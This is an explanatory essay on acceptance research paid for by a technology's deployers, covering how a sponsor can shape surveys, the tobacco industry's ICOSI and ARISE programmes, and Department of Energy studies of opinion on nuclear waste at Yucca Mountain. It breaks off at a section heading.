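# Studies of public acceptance paid for by those who deploy a technology: tobacco, nuclear power, genetically modified food and AI

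## What acceptance research is and where a sponsor can shape it

Acceptance research is the study of whether people accept a technology, why, and what would change their minds. Social scientists have done it on smoking, nuclear power, genetically modified food and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They use opinion surveys, interviews, group discussions, experiments, and meetings at which members of the public hear information, discuss it and state a view. The field is unusual in that its funding tends to come from companies that sell the technology or governments that have committed themselves to it. These funders want to know what the public thinks, but they also have a strong preference about the answer.

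A deployer is an organisation that sells, runs or officially promotes a technology and gains if the public accepts it. This includes companies, but also a government that has declared a preference, even if it owns no reactors and sells no seeds. If the public then refuses the technology, ministers lose votes and money and face years of delay, so a survey that finds support is as valuable to them as to any manufacturer. A government that has yet to decide is a different sort of client, since it loses little if the public says no. Departments within one institution can also differ. Torgersen (2005), in *Wozu Umfragen?* ("What are surveys for?"), describes how, around 1990, the European Commission's industry and research departments wanted rules for genetic engineering on the American model, while its environment department wanted strict ones.

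### Acceptance and acceptability

Elske Bechthold, writing about nuclear waste in Smeddinck's collection *Transdisziplinäre Entsorgungsforschung am Start*, distinguishes acceptance, which is whether people in fact agree to something, from acceptability, which is whether it deserves their agreement in the light of all the reasons. Something can have one without the other. A town may welcome a factory because nobody has told residents what it emits, or oppose a sewage works that any fair weighing of the reasons would favour.

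In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2016), the philosopher Behnam Taebi argues that a survey can count the people who accept a technology but cannot establish whether they are right to. In his view, studies of social acceptance miss some of the morally relevant features of a risk, especially when the risk crosses borders or falls on later generations, so good policy also needs an ethical analysis.

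Researchers disagree about what acceptance is. In *Akzeptanzforschung* (1986), the sociologist Ortwin Renn says people accept a technology only if they have consciously engaged with it and view it positively. Putting up with something the authorities have imposed is not enough. A neighbour who has given up protesting against a power station does not accept it by Renn's definition, but does if toleration counts as acceptance. A deployer that chooses the looser definition will therefore find more acceptance in the same town, even though people's opinions have not changed.

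### How the field began

Acceptance research began with the nuclear industry's trouble with the public. In 1976 Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had run the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, looked back on the early days of nuclear energy and called public acceptance "the question that we missed rather badly". The US National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023), which recounts the remark, dates the start of the research a little earlier. Chauncey Starr argued in 1969 that people accept risks they choose, such as skiing, far more readily than risks others impose on them. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues had 76 people rate a range of technologies. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst on most of the characteristics they measured, and people saw its risks as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and dreadful. This work became known as risk perception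 research, and it offered engineers an explanation for why low accident statistics persuaded so few people.

Research institutes close to the technology began studying the question at about the same time. Otway (1975), in *Risk Assessment and Societal Choices*, a memorandum of an international research institute in Austria, proposed a model of how social and psychological mechanisms affect the acceptance of technological risks. Frederichs and Loeben (1979) wrote about what they called the acceptance problem in *Die Akzeptanzproblematik der Kernenergie*, a volume of the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre's study of large-scale nuclear energy.

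In West Germany, research on public acceptance became known as *Akzeptanzforschung*. Petermann and Scherz (2005), in *TA und (Technik-)Akzeptanz(-forschung)*, trace the word "Akzeptanz" to the mid-1970s, when pollsters began to report sceptical or hostile attitudes to technology, and to nuclear power most of all. Renn reports a poll in which German women rated nuclear physicist the most attractive profession for a husband in 1968, and forester in 1979. Politicians feared for the expansion of nuclear power and for Germany's standing as a place to do business, and their interest and money did much to make the field grow. According to Petermann and Scherz, who worked at the German parliament's office of technology assessment, many politicians used the term so loosely that it could cover anything from militant protest to a reluctance to buy.

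Critics had dismissed acceptance research as "Soziotechnik", or social engineering. Renn, who worked at the nuclear research centre in Jülich, answered that it traces how people perceive and judge a technology and does not look for psychological tricks to make them put up with it. He added that acceptance is too deeply rooted in people for propaganda or public relations to change, so a deployer would do better to reshape the technology. His argument is a serious one, though his employer had an interest in nuclear energy. It addresses what researchers intend and what persuasion can achieve, but not what a client hopes to get for its money. The unease persisted, and at the German sociology congress of 1986 Stefan Summerer, in *Die Krise der Akzeptanzforschung*, spoke of a crisis that was both scientific and political. Demand for the research also continued. In a 2021 survey of the Kopernikus-Projekte,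 a set of German research projects on the energy transition, over 70 percent of the participating researchers thought acceptance research necessary for their own project.

### Eight points at which a sponsor can act

A company that wants to fly delivery drones over a town might hire a research firm to study what residents think. The company can influence the result at eight points, none of which requires anyone to invent an answer.

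A sponsor's influence begins with the choice of question. A company planning drone deliveries, for example, might commission a study of which worries residents have about drones and which reassurances ease them. The study would not measure whether residents want the service at all, or would prefer a post office that stays open later. Nick Pidgeon, a psychologist who studies British attitudes to energy, made a similar point at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Lessons from the Social and Decision Sciences* (2022). He said many people see a bare yes-or-no question about nuclear power as a constraint on debate because they want to compare nuclear power with the other options.

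Next, the sponsor can decide how to describe opposition. The drone company's brief uses the phrase "drone-anxious residents" and requests a study of the causes of their anxiety. That wording treats a woman's objection to noise at six in the morning as anxiety. The sociologist Brian Wynne has made this criticism of survey research on technology in general. As Torgersen summarises it, researchers treat acceptance as normal and refusal as a pathology that needs explaining. A popular version of the same assumption is the deficit model, the idea that people reject a technology because they lack the facts. The evidence for it is poor. The National Academies report that most studies find at best a small positive link between what people know about science and how they view it. Another version is the label "NIMBY" (not in my back yard). Seth Tuler, who studies the siting of nuclear facilities, objected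 at the workshop that an opponent may well support the facility somewhere else or think this proposal flawed.

The choice of whom to ask matters as much. Researchers question a sample of people to learn about a larger population. In 19 out of 20 random samples, the result would fall within the margin of error of the true figure. For a percentage, that margin is at most about 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of people in the sample, which comes to 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 14 points for 50. If the drone company surveys 1,000 people across the whole county and 50 of them live under the flight path, the county figure is precise, but the figure for the people who will hear the drones is nearly worthless, and their answers barely change the total. In other cases, a sponsor can get a more favourable result by asking the neighbours. People who live near some nuclear plants,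 for example, accept nuclear power more than the wider public does.

A sponsor can also shape the result through the wording and the answer options. The company's pollster might ask, "Do you support faster delivery of medicines and parcels by drone?" and offer four answers, three of which count as support: strongly support, support, support with safeguards, oppose. Even a single word can change the result. Torgersen notes that in a 1991 survey across the European Community, 47 percent expected genetic engineering to improve life, but 54 percent had a positive opinion when the question used the word "biotechnology". The margin of error doesn't account for differences in wording, because it covers only the chance variation that comes from random sampling.

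Researchers can measure the effect of wording with a split-ballot test, in which random halves of a sample receive different versions of a question. The National Academies describe an experiment by Ahmed Abdulla and colleagues (2019) that works on the same principle. They asked 1,226 Americans to design a 2050 electricity supply that would halve greenhouse gas emissions. Everyone received the same figures for the performance, emissions and health risks of six energy sources, but only half saw the sources' names. On average, people who did not see the names gave nuclear power about 26 percent of the supply, and people who saw them gave it about 19 percent. A deployer may conclude that the word "nuclear" frightens people away from a good technology, but a critic may answer that the name carries information, for instance about waste and weapons, that a table of emissions and deaths leaves out.

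Stimulus materials are the texts, slides and videos that participants see before they answer. A drone company sponsoring a survey in a town might supply a two-minute film in which a drone brings insulin to a sick child, but no recording of how a drone sounds from a bedroom. The survey would then measure the opinions of people who have seen the film, while the rest of the town has not.

A sponsor can also choose which figure to headline. If 30 percent of residents support the drones, 30 percent oppose them and 40 percent have no view, the company can correctly announce that seven in ten do not object, while a residents' group can correctly announce that seven in ten do not support the plan. In the 1991 survey, people who agreed that genetic engineering would improve life outnumbered the 15 percent who disagreed by three to one, but 80 percent expected telecommunications to improve life. Torgersen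 asks whether genetic engineering counts as accepted on such figures, and concludes that the boundary is fairly arbitrary.

After that, the sponsor decides what to publish. The drone company runs three surveys, finds support at 41, 44 and 58 percent, and issues a press release about the last one. It does not publish the other two, and outsiders cannot know that they exist. It is hard to tell from a published figure what produced it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade group, pays for its own polls, which have always found more support for nuclear power than opposition, except for a period around the Chernobyl accident. The National Academies call this the one poll that consistently reveals support. The wording, sample or timing could each produce such a pattern, and the pattern alone does not show which did.

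Finally, the sponsor decides what to do with the results. Residents tell the researchers that early-morning noise bothers them most. The company could start its flights at nine, but instead it gives the finding to an advertising agency, which makes a campaign about how quiet the drones are.

Opponents of a technology also commission research, and they can shape it at all eight points. A group that wants to keep drones out of the town can hire a pollster to ask, "Would you be happy for unmanned aircraft with cameras to fly over your child's school?" and publish only the answer to that question. An advocacy group also gains members, donations or influence from a result that supports its position. The funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies do, can therefore appear on either side of a dispute.

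### Three uses of the same survey

A deployer can use a survey to decide whether to go ahead, to change its plans, or to change people's minds. Suppose the drone company learns that 44 percent of residents are in favour and 41 percent against, that their main complaint is noise early in the day, and that they trust the local doctors more than anyone else on the subject. Based on the same results, a board that has not committed itself could choose another town, an engineer could schedule flights later in the day and route them over the railway line, and a campaign manager could put a doctor on the posters.

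Renn reports a survey by the Jülich centre in which randomly chosen citizens imagined 20 kinds of speaker talking about nuclear energy on television and rated their credibility from 1 (very credible) to 4 (not at all). Professors at a nuclear research centre came first, with 1.44, while the manager of an industrial company scored 3.10. A simple bias towards the sponsor is unlikely, even though Jülich is itself a nuclear research centre, because opponents of nuclear power also put these professors at the top, level with university scientists at 1.88. A public authority could use the ranking to learn whom citizens want to hear from before a decision, and a reactor operator could use it to pick a spokesman.

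These uses can overlap in a single research plan. In *Suggested Data-Gathering Methods for the Assessment of Attitudes of Nevada Citizens*, Bradbury (1986) advised the US Department of Energy on how to study opinion about a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. She listed four purposes: to assess the project's social impact, to understand and anticipate public responses, to set priorities among possible issues, and to help the department communicate and cooperate with state and local bodies. One of her ten questions for the researchers was whether the strength of people's attitudes pointed to active political involvement, for or against. Officials need to know that whether they want to estimate the project's effect on a community or find out where resistance will form.

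Two techniques fit the third use most naturally. Message testing compares arguments or slogans to find which changes opinion most. The drone company might try "safer than vans" on one group and "jobs for the town" on another. A tracking poll repeats the same questions over time, often to see whether a campaign is working. With 1,000 new respondents in each round, the margin of error on the change between two rounds is about 4 percentage points, so a rise in support from 44 to 47 percent may be due to chance.

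Even the use of these techniques does not prove what a sponsor intends. A health department that wants people to understand a warning label also tests messages, and an open-minded government may track opinion for years to find out whether its policy still has support. Sponsors who do aim to persuade may not succeed. Torgersen holds that campaigns shift opinion only for a limited time and at high cost, and Tuler told the workshop that marketing can harden opposition.

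Better evidence of intent comes from outside the questionnaire, such as whether the decision was still open when the research began. Tuler said that American developers have typically chosen a site and a type of energy before they invite the public to comment. Todd Allen of the University of Michigan asked the speakers for an example of a community that had been free to decide for itself which energy technologies to support, and none of them could name one.

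## Tobacco companies and the social acceptability of smoking, 1977 to 1999

Organizations that deploy a technology rarely explain openly why they want to know what people think of it. The tobacco industry's reasons are public because lawsuits led to the release of more than 47 million pages of its internal papers. In some of these memoranda, minutes and reports, executives worried about the public's falling tolerance of smoking, commissioned research into it, and decided who would see the results.

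### Seven companies form a committee

On 3 December 1976 Tony Garrett, the chairman of Imperial Tobacco in Britain, telephoned Hugh Cullman, the president of Philip Morris International. He proposed that the largest cigarette companies meet discreetly and agree on a common defence on smoking and health. Each would promise not to make voluntary concessions beyond an agreed limit, so that a government wanting more would have to legislate. Garrett feared that otherwise companies and countries "would be picked off one by one". Francey and Chapman (2000) found Cullman's memorandum of the call among the released papers and named their article, *Operation Berkshire*, after Garrett's code name for the plan.

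Tobacco executives met at Shockerwick House, near Bath, on 2 and 3 June 1977. The meeting led the chief executives of seven companies to found the International Committee on Smoking Issues (ICOSI): Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, British American Tobacco (BAT), Imperial, Gallaher, Rothmans and the German firm Reemtsma. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* (McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone, 2008) reconstructs the committee's history from about 1,000 documents. The members endorsed a single position for use everywhere, that whether smoking caused disease was still a matter of "controversy" and that more research was needed.

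ICOSI kept a low profile to avoid bad publicity and the attention of competition authorities. It worked through national manufacturers' associations, trade bodies that could argue the industry's case in each country without linking it to a brand. There were about nine of these associations in early 1978 and 28 by 1981.

The Bath meeting also agreed on three working parties to study the benefits of smoking, other possible causes of the diseases blamed on it, and its social acceptability. The companies disbanded the group on benefits after one meeting because a court might read its studies as encouragement to smoke. The Social Acceptability Working Party lasted longest and produced the most.

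### Public tolerance becomes a research subject

The working party described its subject as "the level of acceptance of cigarette smoking in society", so the industry was studying acceptance, although it spoke of social acceptability.

The group's chairman, C. Dennis Durden, vice president for public affairs at R.J. Reynolds, opened a meeting in July 1977 by arguing that health officials believed they had won the argument about smokers' own health and had therefore turned to the social acceptability of smoking. He acknowledged that opinion surveys showed "more and more of the American public" agreeing with the industry's opponents. SourceWatch's *International Committee on Smoking Issues Working Party on Social Acceptability of Smoking* describes the meeting papers, which also contained a chart of lost sales. The industry believed that Americans had smoked 90 billion fewer cigarettes in 1976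 than they otherwise would have. Durden saw no real chance of improvement unless the companies challenged the growing belief that smoke harmed nonsmokers.

The working party's first report, in October 1977, made that belief the main target. It warned that the industry would "run grave risks of further reverses" until society believed that smoking did not harm nonsmokers nearby, and urged ICOSI to develop measures to block government action and influence public opinion. A 44-page position paper, drafted by an American law firm, followed in 1978 and argued that secondhand smoke did not harm nonsmokers.

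The working party ran its large survey in 1978, only after that first report, and studied attitudes to the social acceptability of smoking in eleven countries. McDaniel and colleagues do not list the questions, so their readers cannot judge whether the wording was fair. They report that ICOSI presented the results at a workshop for the national associations in 1979 and gave the associations the data and analyses. McDaniel and colleagues mention no publication outside the industry.

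Other papers show what the associations were supposed to do with such findings. A project update dated 20 May 1979, when the associations began a joint meeting in Zurich, said in capital letters that the industry must "start trying to mold public opinion favorably". The update, quoted in SourceWatch's *Social Acceptability Working Party*, added that negative attitudes would harden into strong beliefs if left alone, but that there was still time to attack them in most countries. At another meeting that year, a Reemtsma executive wanted the associations to hear how much the issue was costing the industry in sales. The survey probably helped to persuade the associations to act. McDaniel and colleagues note that some were reluctant to act on issues that the local press and public had not yet noticed, for fear of drawing attention to them.

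The working party had settled on its aim before it collected the data, so the survey could help it choose a method but was unlikely to change that aim.

The American industry's own pollsters gave it similar information. The Tobacco Institute, the trade association of the large American manufacturers, commissioned polls from the Roper and Chilton organisations. SourceWatch's *Public favors smoking restrictions* reports that the polls found wide and growing support for limits on smoking in public, including among smokers. These results show no sign that the pollsters were flattering their client. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes a 1978 report in which Roper recommended that the Institute respond by "developing and widely publicizing clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that passive smoking was harmless. Roper had measured the public's worry accurately, but it advised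 the Institute to relieve that worry with a medical finding that no one had yet made.

An industry summary of the same year, *SOSAS research identified the following six issue areas* (1978), lists six influences on opinion about the social acceptability of smoking: passive smoking, annoyance and courtesy, social cost, government intrusion, the industry's credibility and the image of the smoker. It also proposes courses of action. A company might remedy some of these grievances, such as annoyance, while the industry could encourage complaints about government intrusion.

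ICOSI went on to test Project Mayfly, a template for publicity campaigns that the national associations could run to "influence, modify, or change public opinion" about the industry, smokers and smoking. Trials took place in Australia and New Zealand, and the industry considered them successful. In Malaysia, ICOSI and the local manufacturers' council designed interview-style research on the perceived benefits of smoking, views of the anti-smoking movement, and the situations in which people accepted smoking. According to McDaniel and colleagues, its purpose was to provide evidence against the need for restrictions.

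### The Social Costs/Social Values project

The working party's largest project addressed the argument, which health campaigners and particularly the World Health Organization had begun to make, that smoking cost everyone money through medical bills, absence from work, cleaning and fires. The companies were particularly worried about employers. If enough managers concluded that anti-smoking programmes would raise profits, the working party expected "an avalanche" of such programmes, larger than anything governments and charities were running.

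In a paper from about 1978, ICOSI tried to make the argument look absurd by extending it. It said that if smokers were a burden on society, so were people who ate too much, drank coffee or took no exercise, and that consistency would require taxing them too. The industry turned to academics for a fuller answer.

In 1979 ICOSI adopted the working party's plan to recruit and fund scholars in secret. George Berman, a consultant who had worked for Philip Morris, helped to organise it. According to SourceWatch, he brought in the economists Robert Tollison and Richard Wagner that year. The sociologist Peter Berger also took part. He attended Philip Morris executive meetings and, according to SourceWatch's *Peter L. Berger*, contributed to *Smoking and Society*, a book that the industry financed. In this project and a later one, the industry drew on sociology, political science, anthropology, psychology,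 philosophy and economics (Landman, Cortese and Glantz, 2008, *Tobacco industry sociological programs to influence public beliefs about smoking*).

These scholars were to produce arguments that avoided health and medicine. Landman lists four in a short account of the study: that smoking has social benefits, that cigarette taxes are regressive, that anti-smoking campaigners act out of self-interest, and that it is wrong to apply cost-benefit analysis to smoking. The project also aimed to "drive a wedge" between campaigners and ordinary nonsmokers, who might not share the campaigners' zeal.

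Leaving health out also suited the companies for legal reasons. An American manufacturer would help the people suing it if it admitted smoking was dangerous, and would invite new suits if it called smoking healthy. A BAT lawyer described this as a "tightrope policy". A philosopher writing about liberty or an economist writing about taxes could defend smoking without discussing the health risks.

Some of the arguments were respectable. An economist with no tobacco money might well argue that cigarette taxes are regressive, taking a larger share of income from poorer people. But journal readers assume that an author chose the topic, and they give the argument weight partly for that reason. Landman and colleagues found that the scholars spread the industry's arguments without fully acknowledging their relationship with it. Readers could not know that the industry had picked the topic and left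 out the scholars who would have argued the other side.

In May 1981 the project held a conference at the University of Pennsylvania on cost-benefit analysis in the regulation of consumer products. The title did not mention cigarettes, but six of the eight speakers were industry consultants. Only 22 of the 10,000 people invited came, but the conference gave the industry proceedings, published as a book, that it could associate with a university. The project also led to an article, "The Social Costs of Smoking", in the magazine *Policy Review*, and to a programme that trained the national associations to produce their own data on smoking's social benefits.

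McDaniel and colleagues list the project under 1978 to 1981, while Landman and colleagues follow it to 1989. Its methods certainly continued after 1981. According to SourceWatch's *Cash for Comments Economists Network*, Tollison and a partner claimed by the end of 1985 to have recruited 42 professors for the Tobacco Institute. The professors' main task was to write opinion pieces on assigned subjects for local newspapers, and they earned a bonus for contacting their elected representatives.

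### ARISE and the science of enjoyment

In 1988 the US Surgeon General concluded that nicotine was addictive. This threatened one of the industry's main defences, that smokers freely choose to smoke. Several companies responded by backing a new network of academics, which became Associates for Research in Substances of Enjoyment, or ARISE, at a meeting in Zurich in 1990. Its leader was David Warburton, a British psychologist with tobacco funding who held that nicotine was not addictive and improved mental performance.

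The network's one theme was that cigarettes, like coffee, tea, chocolate and moderate drinking, gave people pleasure, and that pleasure was good for health. It portrayed people who warned against these things as puritans who did harm by making others feel guilty. Much of the argument's appeal came from grouping cigarettes with the other treats, since few people would want the state to act against chocolate.

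ARISE grew out of a 1989 conference in Florence, which *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* (Bartlett, Garry and McCambridge, 2023) regards as a credible contribution to science. Contributors to the conference book included current and future leading researchers on addiction. Most contributors to the next book belonged to the network's core group. Meetings followed every two years, in Venice, Brussels, Amsterdam, Rome and finally Kyoto in 1999. In 1994, the network replaced "Substances" with "Science" in its name at a tobacco company's request.

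The minutes of the Zurich meeting are contradictory. Members were to be apolitical and act as independent scientists, but also to advise on legislative reports and comment on proposed laws. A London public relations firm, Fishburn Hedges, ran the publicity. In 1994 it told agencies abroad that the goal was to make ARISE a credible and permanent international network whose views reached "international opinion formers". Bartlett and colleagues point out that these were journalists, policymakers and the public, not other scientists.

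As part of its publicity, ARISE polled office workers in several countries about stress, relaxation and pleasure, and put the results into press releases instead of peer-reviewed papers. Outlook India quotes a memorandum showing that a draft questionnaire for a survey on workplace stress had gone to Philip Morris's senior lawyer and its director of regulatory affairs for comment. According to the same memorandum, an "informal" budget committee of tobacco companies would approve major spending. Newspaper readers would have seen a network of scholars and a finding about office life, and could not have told from the published figures whether the lawyer had changed a question.

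The network judged its success largely by its media coverage. This coverage is evidence that journalists repeated the message, but not that the message changed readers' views on smoking.

ARISE is also an example of a method passing from one industry to another. Its supporters at various times included Guinness, Nestlé, Coca-Cola, the Miller brewery and Kraft, the last two of which Philip Morris owned. In the mid-1990s large alcohol companies set up their own policy centre, and four ARISE members wrote chapters for its 1999 book *Alcohol and Pleasure*. Warburton was the only one of the four to mention his connection to ARISE. By 2001 the tobacco companies had stopped funding him. He had already applied the model for a wine company, with a survey that claimed to have discovered "kitchen performance anxiety".

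### Results the companies did not want

As well as using friendly academics, ICOSI commissioned a British firm, METRA, to analyse the industry's own figures around 1978, when the European Community was considering limits on cigarette advertising. METRA compared advertising spending with tobacco consumption between 1958 and 1978 and found no significant relationship. The companies had hoped for this result, because there is little point in banning advertising that does not raise consumption.

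METRA also concluded from the same work that people smoked less when cigarettes cost more. ICOSI wanted the firm to drop this finding, but METRA refused. ICOSI then decided not to give the finding to the European Commission, because some governments might have responded by raising prices. It sent the Community two papers that argued an advertising ban would not reduce smoking and questioned the link between smoking and disease. The Community did not pass the legislation at that time, but the papers may not have been the reason, since there was other lobbying too.

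ICOSI did not publish its study of advertising bans in Scandinavia either. It had commissioned the research for its defence of advertising, but the study found that price increases and health campaigns had directly reduced consumption. A few years later, the International Advertising Association issued *Tobacco Advertising Bans and Consumption in 16 Countries* (1983) and a revised version (1986), both edited by the marketing professor J.J. Boddewyn. The report concluded that bans had not brought any significant fall in smoking. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008) shows from the industry's papers and court testimony that BAT had written both versions. The Tobacco Institute helped to arrange for Boddewyn to present the findings to Congress and the press.

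The METRA and Scandinavian studies dealt with sales, not attitudes, so they are not strictly acceptance research, but they are still the best evidence of how ICOSI handled results from outside researchers. METRA appears to have done its job honestly and stood up to its client, and a check on its methods would have found nothing wrong. This did not help the Commission, because the contract let ICOSI decide what to pass on.

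### Objections and accurate research inside the companies

Some of the industry's own scientists disliked what ICOSI was doing. When its medical research group met in July 1977, the three scientists from British companies accepted that smoking directly caused several diseases. The delegates of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds replied that a statistical association could not establish a cause, and the group's report largely reflected their view. But in 1978, when ICOSI planned to pursue only research with results that would favour the industry, the group called this "unethical" and "downright stupid", and criticised several of ICOSI's position papers as biased and inaccurate. The board disbanded the group in September 1979.

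At a conference in Sydney in March 1978, BAT's researchers noted that the case against smoking had long ceased to be controversial among scientists. They feared that ICOSI's programme would take money away from useful work on safer products. A BAT paper of May 1980 recommended that the company change its public position, because almost no independent scientist or doctor believed it. The paper dealt mainly with the company's credibility and argued that "by giving a little we may gain a lot". It proposed admitting only that smoking was probably harmful to "a small percentage of heavy smokers".

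In *Tobacco industry consumer research on socially acceptable cigarettes*, Ling and Glantz identified 28 projects since the 1970s in which Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, BAT and Lorillard tried to develop cigarettes that would bother other people less. Some of these cigarettes gave off less visible sidestream smoke, which rises from the burning end between puffs, and others smelled less. The companies described the products to smokers, then had people try them or sold them in test markets.

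Many smokers told the researchers that they felt strong social pressure not to smoke, and that the pressure grew as they met more smoking restrictions. The idea of a less offensive cigarette appealed to large groups of them, but almost every product failed when they tried it. Smokers would not give up their satisfaction for other people's benefit. They also said that only removing secondhand smoke entirely would satisfy nonsmokers, and many preferred a smoke-free room to a cigarette that gave off less smoke.

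This was acceptance research paid for by a deployer. The companies learned from it that redesigning their product would not make it acceptable, that restrictions influenced smokers' attitudes, and that many smokers liked the result. If the funding had biased the findings in the companies' favor, they would have heard that their new cigarettes were a success.

This is probably because the companies needed these answers to be right. A manufacturer that believes a flattering survey and launches a cigarette nobody wants will lose a great deal of money, and its product managers know that the test market will expose the error. A survey meant to produce a headline carries no such risk, because a misleading result serves the sponsor as well as a true one if nobody finds out. The same company could therefore be an honest or a dishonest client, depending on how it planned to use the result. Anyone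 judging a sponsored study needs to know that planned use as well as the sponsor's name.

A company can mislead the public by withholding its research. Legislators debated smoking restrictions for most of this period, and the industry had evidence that smokers themselves often welcomed them. Yet in 1995 a joint committee of manufacturers agreed to develop public messages promoting the "accommodation" of smokers and nonsmokers in the same places and claiming that science had not shown secondhand smoke to be harmful.

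### How the files came open

Hardly any of this was known at the time. In the mid-1990s whistle-blowers inside the industry circulated some of its documents, and the first research based on them appeared in 1995. In 1998 the state of Minnesota and a health insurer settled a lawsuit against the major manufacturers, and a wider settlement that year between the companies and the attorneys general of 46 states made millions more documents public. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) credits these documents with changing how governments and scientists dealt with the industry. The documents also helped to prompt a treaty that limits the industry's part in policymaking.

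Searching the files was then fairly easy. Francey and Chapman came across a mention of Operation Berkshire, typed "Berkshire" into Philip Morris's document website, and got 157 results, most of them about the plan. Witnesses in American lawsuits were identifying ARISE by the late 1990s. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that it was by then no longer useful to the companies, which may be why it ended.

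The archive has gaps. BAT opened its depository at Guildford in England almost a year after the one in Minnesota, apparently so that it could search the papers again for material to withhold. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM, 2004) criticised BAT for this and for continuing to claim legal privilege, the rule that protects communications between lawyers and their clients. Ron Tully, who ran the body that succeeded ICOSI in the 1990s, alleged in 1998 that he had destroyed a million pages on the board's instructions. His word alone is not enough to establish this, because the board had accused him of financial misconduct.

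People who interpret the documents have interests too. When Francey and Chapman wrote their article, Francey was a lawyer for a coalition suing the industry in Australia, and Chapman was a member of the coalition. McDaniel and Malone had been consultants to the US Department of Justice in its case against Philip Morris. An anti-smoking foundation paid for SourceWatch's tobacco pages. People looking for misconduct will also choose search terms that find it, and may pass over dull memoranda in which a company behaved well. But these writers cite the documents by name or number, so a sceptical reader can look them up, which nobody could do with the Scandinavian study when it was finished.

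Bero notes that most corporate sectors offer no such view of their dealings. Bartlett and colleagues doubt that another archive like this one will open soon, although Gilmore and colleagues point to growing evidence from other industries' internal papers. The tobacco record does not show what a nuclear operator or a seed company did with its surveys. Cigarettes are also an extreme case, since few products kill so many of their customers, and those deaths led to the lawsuits that opened the files. The record does show how little an outsider would have known without these files. Someone following the public record in 1985 could have read *Policy Review* and the report on sixteen countries, and might have been suspicious of both, but could not have known about METRA's finding on prices or the smokers who preferred smoke-free rooms.

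Making company files public can also discourage companies from writing things down. In February 1986 a lawyer for Brown & Williamson, BAT's American subsidiary, advised the group to "cease producing information in Canada, Germany, Brazil and other places" that might help people suing it. A company that followed such advice would have less to hide, but it would also lose some of the honest research its scientists and market researchers had been doing.

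## Nuclear waste in Nevada: two rival studies of the same public

The tobacco companies' research became public through lawsuits, but much of the American research on attitudes to nuclear power was public from the start, because the federal government paid for it and published the reports. The Department of Energy needed a community that would accept the waste from nuclear power stations. In the 1980s and 1990s its money also went to the state of Nevada, one of its firmest opponents, while the nuclear industry ran its own polls of Nevadans.

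### Surveys and phobias

Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981) at Battelle, which ran the department's Pacific Northwest Laboratory, tried to collect every American survey on nuclear power. For *Nuclear Power and the Public*, they screened about 230 surveys, including some 100 from a similar exercise in 1977. They put most trust in questions that national polling firms had asked several times over the years.

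Some of the results suited the department. Support for building more nuclear plants in the United States still exceeded opposition by 5 to 10 percentage points, and a large majority did not want to permanently close existing ones. But most people opposed a plant near their own home, and acceptance of a nearby plant had been falling since the early 1970s. Support for more plants dropped after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Men's attitudes returned almost to their earlier level within two years, but women's did not.

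Rankin and colleagues could also check the surveys against actual votes. Voters in Maine, Missouri and South Dakota rejected proposals to restrict nuclear power, and voters in Oregon approved one, as polls taken beforehand had pointed to.

Rankin and colleagues recorded opponents' reasons and reported results that differed on what worried people most. When interviewers asked an open question, opponents most often mentioned reactor accidents, then radiation from normal operation, then waste. When interviewers read out a list of issues, people worried slightly more about waste than about reactor safety. For one national survey, the report used regression analysis, which estimates how much each belief contributes to an overall attitude. Reactor safety had three to four times the weight of waste in people's views on a plant within five miles.

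Three years later Robert DuPont, a psychiatrist who ran a phobia clinic in Maryland, persuaded the department that opposition to nuclear power might be an irrational phobia. It agreed to pay him $85,000 to study whether people could overcome these fears. The New Zealand newspaper the *Press* quoted him in *Nuclear fear a phobia* (1984) as calling the fear "widespread, irrational, and aggressively exploited by the political opposition". He found it paradoxical that more people feared nuclear plants than cigarettes.

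A phobia is a fear out of proportion to the danger, so anyone studying how to overcome one is already assuming that the danger is small. DuPont could have concluded that the treatment worked if his subjects grew calmer, or that the phobia was stubborn if they did not, but neither result could have shown that they had good reason to worry. He may have been right that reactors were safer than people thought, but evidence for that has to come from reactors, not patients. In his comparison with cigarettes, he also ignores Chauncey Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks.

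The Battelle findings fit the phobia theory badly. Opponents gave specific reasons, and opinion shifted after an accident and then partly recovered, as one would expect if people were responding to events. A psychiatrist could reply that a phobia can also begin with a fright. Settling the matter would require studying whether people's fears changed sensibly when the evidence about safety changed, but the department had hired DuPont to reduce the fears.

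The department's staff and contractors did not all agree on this. In 1986 Bradbury, writing for one of the contractors, told the department that lay people consider more than the expected number of deaths, such as how fairly a technology distributes its risks and benefits. She cited an Austrian study in which policymakers had underestimated how much the public minded the psychological risks of nuclear power. Her advice does not seem to have convinced everyone, since Slovic, Layman and Flynn wrote a few years later in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste* that many officials and industry experts still attributed opposition to "irrationality and ignorance".

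### One candidate site

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the Department of Energy had to find a site to bury the country's most radioactive waste. In 1986 it narrowed the search to sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington state. In December 1987 Congress told it to investigate only Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The waste would have to stay isolated there for at least 10,000 years.

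The act required the department to give the affected state grants to check the department's work. The grants came from the Nuclear Waste Fund, into which producers and owners of nuclear waste pay fees. Nevada could use them to study the repository's effects on its residents, run its own tests at the site and inform Nevadans about the project. The department tried to limit the state's independent testing through guidelines that a federal appeals court ruled unlawful in December 1985. The state's tests only had to be scientifically justifiable, use competent contractors and not unreasonably delay the project.

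The state of Nevada also had an interest in the results. In 1989 the legislature declared its "adamant opposition" to the repository and made it illegal to store high-level radioactive waste in the state. A survey showing that the repository would scare away tourists was as useful to Nevada's officials as one showing public support was to the industry, so both sides' research deserves the same suspicion.

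### The Nevada Initiative

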